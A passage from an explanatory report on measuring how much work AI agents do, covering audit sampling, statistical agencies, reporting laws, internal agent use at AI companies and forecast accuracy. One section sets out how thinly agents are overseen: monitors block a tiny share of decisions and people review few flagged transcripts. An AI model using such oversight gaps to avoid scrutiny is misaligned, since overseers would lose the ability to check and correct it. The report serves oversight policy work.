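Reviewers have to read what the agents did, which may include a company's billing code or a patient's notes. Auditors can reduce the risk of disclosure by working on the customer's premises and keeping only a verdict, such as "software, reversible, accepted". Some customers will still refuse. If they refuse access to 100 of the 400 sampled jobs and reviewers accept 180 of the other 300, the rate is still 60 percent, but anywhere from none to all of the 100 unreviewed jobs could be sound. The true share in the sample could then be anywhere from 45 to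 70 percent, a much wider range than the margin of error. A rule that makes access a condition of the service contract would help more than a larger sample.

Statistical agencies have an advantage here because the law already requires them to keep data confidential. Goldschlag recommends that AI companies give them lists of business customers, which the agencies would match to their own records, much as they already do with patent holders. This would also solve a classification problem. A vendor usually knows which firm pays, but statisticians assign an industry to each physical workplace, and one firm may run workplaces in different industries, such as a hospital and a software office.

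Trade secrets are harder to deal with. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. As a result, readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing went to safety work was also dropped partway through the assessment.

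Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals. But because there are only a few leading companies, a total can reveal individual companies' figures. If three companies report, any two that share their figures can subtract them from the total to get the third's. Governments could instead publish growth rates or broad ranges and keep the exact numbers for officials.

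Many agents also run on several vendors' models. If an agent developer uses one model to plan the billing repair and another to write the code, the developer and both vendors could each report a completion, even though neither vendor sees the whole job. Subagents, the copies an agent assigns parts of a job, could add more. A workable rule would be to let only the company that delivers the result to the customer count the completion. That company would attach one job number to every request it sends, and the model vendors would report only tokens and tool calls under that number. This would still miss agents that run on a company's own computers with downloaded models, so statisticians would have to ask the companies that run them.

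### Who collects what now

The United States has the most detailed plans, but its surveys mostly measure whether firms use AI. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey covers up to 850,000 firms but doesn't include AI questions every year. The Bureau added a question about AI spending to its Annual Integrated Economic Survey for 2025, which may eventually show how much firms pay for AI, but as of mid-2026 it had published results only for 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' two main sources on jobs, a monthly household survey and a yearly survey of occupations and wages, have no AI questions. Researchers combine them with estimates of how exposed each occupation is to AI.

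The definitions differ so much that estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 run from 9 to 78 percent, according to Goldschlag. The highest comes from an executive survey that counted robots and self-driving vehicles as AI-related technology. Data from Ramp, an expense management company, show that 48 percent of its customers had paid AI subscriptions in February 2026, but its customers aren't typical of American businesses.

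*Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), describes a congressional directive, attached to the 2026 federal budget, for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on the economy, including job loss and creation. Nine senators from both parties followed up with a letter in the spring of 2026. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had already proposed an AI Workforce Research Hub to coordinate such work, and two bills would establish one. The Economic Innovation Group, the think tank that published Goldschlag's report, identifies the bills as Senator Jim Banks's AI Workforce PREPARE Act and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

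Goldschlag's June 2026 report makes eleven recommendations, most of which extend existing surveys. The Census Bureau would ask about AI every year, and the monthly survey of hiring and layoffs would add a question on how many of each were due to AI. Officials would add workers' occupations to the quarterly employment records that states collect for unemployment insurance. Those records cover millions of workers, so they could show which occupations are shrinking without relying on a small sample. Two recommendations would provide evidence about the work itself by having AI companies share data with the agencies and publish usage statistics by a common method. Without them, the programme would show who uses AI and what happens to their staff, but not how much work the agents do.

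Other organizations compile existing data series. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a public set of AI Economic Indicators in June. A staff note from the Federal Reserve (2026) includes METR's time horizons in its data file but no token price series, because much of the pricing is confidential.

European law provides some records of AI use but few statistics. Once the rules for high-risk AI systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use them to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. An auditor could sample those logs, but the Act doesn't require anyone to total them. The Act also lists the number of registered users among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and presumes that a model with more than 10,000 business users has a high impact on the market. User counts measure how widely a model has spread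 rather than how much work it does, because a business that gives it one job a month counts the same as one that gives it a million. In Britain the evidence comes mainly from surveys, including the fortnightly business survey of the Office for National Statistics.

In the US, California requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York has passed similar rules. Pistillo and colleagues find that these laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models mostly do not require specific information about how much work companies hand to agents. A California state agency has recommended making such reporting compulsory.

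### Work inside the AI companies

The companies that build the best agents also use them heavily for their own work, which doesn't appear in their revenue or published customer figures. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. No customer paid for that run, which took about 880,000 agent-hours and generated 130 billion tokens for one accepted completion.

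OpenAI reports the ratio of agent time to staff time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, and by November the ratio was 5.7. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company calculates agent-workdays by adding up the running time of all its agents, including subagents and parallel runs, and dividing by eight hours. The 84 percent rise in three months could come from more work, slower runs or more agents attempting the same task.

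Anthropic has proposed measures closer to what overseers want. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the first. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded each kind on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

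By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general request while people supervise. More than 90 percent of the work was at least at the level below, where AI does large pieces under close direction, and none was fully autonomous. The jump to 26 percent may exaggerate the change. If many tasks were already just short of the "AI leads" level in February, a modest improvement would have been enough to move them all into it. An average can also hide the riskiest case. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may be slightly involved in most research while AI runs every step of one line of it, and they want companies to report such lines separately.

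Automatic monitors blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is at most 0.0001 percent of all transcripts. Because these 50 are the flags with the highest priority, they can't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest. Reviewing 400 randomly chosen transcripts each week would make that estimate possible, and would take only eight times as many reviews as now.

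Chan and colleagues list 14 measures of automated AI research and grade each by how feasible and how sensitive it is. Some are easy to collect. For example, a company already knows what share of its research budget goes on computing instead of staff, though that share also rises when the company pays for a bigger training run. The most useful measure for overseers is one of the hardest to collect. It is based on random samples of agents' code changes, data analyses and training logs, and shows how many had defects, how serious the defects were and when someone found them, with separate figures for each level of human review. Companies would have to label which parts of the work AI produced and agree on what counts as a defect. This is fairly easy for code, but a flaw in a research paper may come to light years later.

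Google DeepMind's figures show why several measures are needed together. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company found no significant speed-up in its overall progress. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that at the end of November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October finding is stronger evidence because it rests on measurements over time with a baseline, though Kavukcuoglu's interview may reflect later models.

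METR found faster progress at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a summary by Globaia, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. The two companies measured progress differently, which may explain part of the gap between them.

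### How forecasts from these indicators have done

METR made the best-known forecast from an indicator of agents' abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Extending that trend gives a forecast to compare with METR's later estimates.

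| Model | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | With doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1 hour 25 minutes | 2 hours 7 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 hours 35 minutes | 6 hours | about 12 hours |

The forecast was right about the direction but far too slow. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the bottom of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, is twice the forecast. A six-year average lags when growth speeds up, and the paper had noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. The four-month column fits better, but it uses hindsight. The Searchless Journal's *Anthropic's Data Shows AI Is Now Building AI 8x Faster* attributes the four-month rate to an Anthropic report of June 2026. METR also enlarged its panel in January 2026, so its two estimates come from different sets of tasks.

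Forecasts that start from staff productivity have an extra weak point because they must convert it into overall progress. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling its pace of progress through AI's help to staff would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this conversion. It interprets the estimate to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that 5 times would be enough. METR's estimate for October, a doubling caused mostly by AI, favours Redwood Research, because it is hard to believe that Anthropic's staff had become 40 times as productive within months. But if the true speed-up was only 1.3 times, both conversions could still be right.

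OpenAI's forecast was a goal, announced in autumn 2025, of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared on 6 September that the company had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November, when agents finished 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. OpenAI's claim and these figures can both be true because the definition sets no success rate, so a system that completes one multi-day task in ten arguably meets it.

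OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders will be able to check whether the company has met this goal only if it publishes beforehand which tasks count, what share of them the system must complete, and who will judge the results.
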